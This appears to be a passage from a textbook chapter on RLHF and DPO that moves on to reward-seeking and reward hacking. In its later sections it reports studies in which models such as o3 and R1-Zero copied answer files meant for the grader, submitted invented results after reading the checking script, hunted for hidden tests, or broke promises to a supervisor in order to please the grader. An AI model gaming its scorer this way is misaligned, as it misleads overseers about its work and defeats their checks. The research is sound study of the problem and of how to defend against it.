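A reward model is reliable only for answers like those in its training data. A policy that searches for the highest reward will tend to find strange answers that the reward model overrates, just as the catalogue policies favoured actions that looked good by luck. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. For a given prompt, the policy maximises the average over its own answers of

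r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Here a *small* β makes the policy concentrate on the best answers, whereas a large β does this in the model of the noisily rational person.

The best policy has an exact formula:

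π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Substituting this into the objective leaves β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. It has the same exponential form as in maximum-entropy IRL, except that it starts from the reference model's probabilities instead of a uniform distribution.

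Suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and B's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the probability of B rises to 0.23. With β = 0.5 it rises to 0.45, and with β = 0.1 to more than 0.999.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the rearranged formula makes a separate reward model unnecessary. It expresses the reward of an answer in terms of the policy that is best for that reward. The awkward term is β log Z, because calculating Z means adding up over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. If people preferred answer w to answer l, the probability of that choice is

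σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula. In the example with β = 1, B's probability went from 0.1 to 0.232 and A's from 0.9 to 0.768. The two logarithms are 0.84 and −0.16, and their difference is 1, which is the reward gap the example began with.

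Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, most strongly when the policy ranks them in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the usual two-stage method on summarising, dialogue and controlling the tone of a text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is also much simpler, since the model doesn't have to generate answers during training. However, it learns only from answers already in the data, while the two-stage method can score new ones. The derivation treats a whole answer as one action, and *From r to Q* (2024) reworks it for the token-level MDP.

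Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Skalse and colleagues found the same harmless ambiguity for comparisons of whole histories.

### A learned reward that no longer learns

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states that the reward model and the reference model are both fixed while the policy trains. DPO has no separate reward model, but it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. In both methods, people's preferences enter at one stage, and the machine then optimises the resulting objective as though it were certain. This is Russell's standard model with an objective that is estimated rather than handwritten. Unlike a robot in an assistance game, a language model trained this way has no incentive to ask for more evidence of what people want unless the reward model happens to score questions highly.

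When DeepSeek's researchers trained against a fixed helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on competitive programming fell. They therefore used learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage. They avoided learned rewards for reasoning tasks, partly because retraining a reward model whenever the policy exploited a flaw in it would take a lot of computing power. Developers who are uncertain about the reward can collect new comparisons and start again, but the machine itself does not represent that uncertainty.

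### Does the trained model want reward?

An MDP defines the agent's goal as a high return, but training a system by reinforcement learning doesn't imply that the system itself has reward as its goal. R1-Zero's update used the numbers 1.73 and −0.58 to change the network's parameters after the answers were finished. The network never received these numbers as input, and the update didn't require it to have any concept of reward.

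Alex Turner made this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task instead of completing the task without getting the reward. For example, an agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would be a reward optimiser if it preferred the reward signal to eating pizza. Turner's claim covers policy gradient methods such as PPO, in which reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. That computation might be directed at pizza, at reward or at something that occurred alongside both. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level learned to run to the right, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it.

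The opposing view is that extensive training tends to produce systems that try to score well, because such systems will score well in many different environments. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, took this side in the 2026 Hinton Lectures. In the version he and Wiblin published, Wiblin's summary is that current training methods produce models that aim for high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes trains them to cheat more cleverly.

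The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They further trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. The first set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that followed the grader would break the promise more often after training on the first set, and a model that followed its developers would do so more often after training on the second.

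They tested snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, the model's sensitivity to the grader's supposed preferences also tended to rise during training, while its sensitivity in comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader against its developers' wishes. But it comes from one training run without safety training, and the trend varied from test to test. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

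Turner is still right that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning guarantees a reward optimiser, but this offers less reassurance about any particular model. Højmark and colleagues accept the distinction and count a model as *reward-seeking* only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour. This condition is weaker than Turner's, because a model can take account of its grader without preferring reward to everything else.

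Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a more general criticism. They use the name *objective satisfaction assumption* for the belief that training yields a model that really does optimise its objective. The shortfall from the best possible policy is the sum of three errors, none of which can be negative:

- *approximation error*, because a network of limited size can't represent every policy;
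- *estimation error*, because training uses a finite sample of situations;
- *optimisation error*, because training stops before it finds the best parameters.

The assumption holds only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice. But this shows little, since even a Go program that makes one poor move in a thousand games violates it. Of the three, estimation error matters most for the dispute about goals. The coin was always on the right in training, so the data fit both "get the coin" and "go right".

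Maier and colleagues argue that these errors, together with mistakes in the objective itself, make it dangerous to optimise a general-purpose system without limit. They rely on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. They want a limit because nobody can predict the point at which more optimisation will start to make things worse. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the point is near or that every gap between a measure and its purpose leads to disaster.

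### A scorer inside the world

In an MDP, the reward function is part of the problem's definition, so the agent's actions can change the state but not the function that scores it. In actual training, a program calculates the score, and an agent that can run commands may be able to access that program.

In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the general problem in *Embedded Agency*, contrasting someone playing a video game with someone living inside one. An MDP describes the player, who sees the game through a screen, acts through a controller and can think about the whole game from outside. Any real machine is an inhabitant, with no such fixed boundary. It is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and it is made of the same material, so events can damage or alter its reasoning.

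An MDP can represent tampering with the reward if the modeller includes the scoring program in the state and defines the reward as that program's output. Suppose an agent can either try to fix some software, which works 60% of the time, or edit the test script so that it always reports success. This is a valid MDP, but its optimal policy is to edit the script, because the agent is now rewarded for the script's output and not for what the designer intended. The model also leaves out the agent's own computation, so it doesn't cover an agent that can rewrite itself.

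*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring process. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 language models did this on office-like computing tasks, such as searching logs or speeding up a program. Each model worked in a closed environment where it could reach the grading scripts and some related files, as is common in public tests. The instructions didn't mention grading or cheating, and an honest solution was always available. An automatic check searched each model's commands for six kinds of exploit. Thaman reviewed 50 of the flagged runs by hand and found that 47 had been flagged correctly.

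In one run, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, a task that takes about eight steps. It listed the directory, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two steps. In another run, R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted invented figures with an empty model file.

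The table gives the percentage of runs with an exploit for some of the models. The hard versions took more work to complete honestly but offered the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

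DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero began as the same text-prediction model, so the gap between their cheating rates must come from their later training. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 0.1 to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5% for R1-Zero. Thaman links the difference to training dominated by reinforcement learning, but calls this an association because V3 also had supervised training that R1-Zero lacked, which might have discouraged cheating by itself. The two Claude models also had reinforcement learning, as part of a broader programme, and hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks.

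Two studies from November 2026 reached rather different results on cheating by newer models. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, 38 of 2,912 runs by 14 models (1.3%) included an attempt to exploit the scoring. Eight of these earned any reward, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard programming problems in an environment from which the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answers anyway, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix or scanning the disk for hidden tests. The two results are compatible because the attempts in Gui's study were concentrated on the hardest problems, where Thaman also found more cheating. Gui suggests, plausibly, that the models picked up the habit in training environments that did leak answers, but tests on finished models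 can't confirm this.

Keeping the scorer out of the model's reach works well where possible. Thaman removed the grader's files from the workspace, protected the scoring scripts and checked intermediate steps. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. In effect, these measures restore the boundary that an MDP assumes. They can't do this when the scorer is a person reading the answer, because the answer has to reach that person to be scored.
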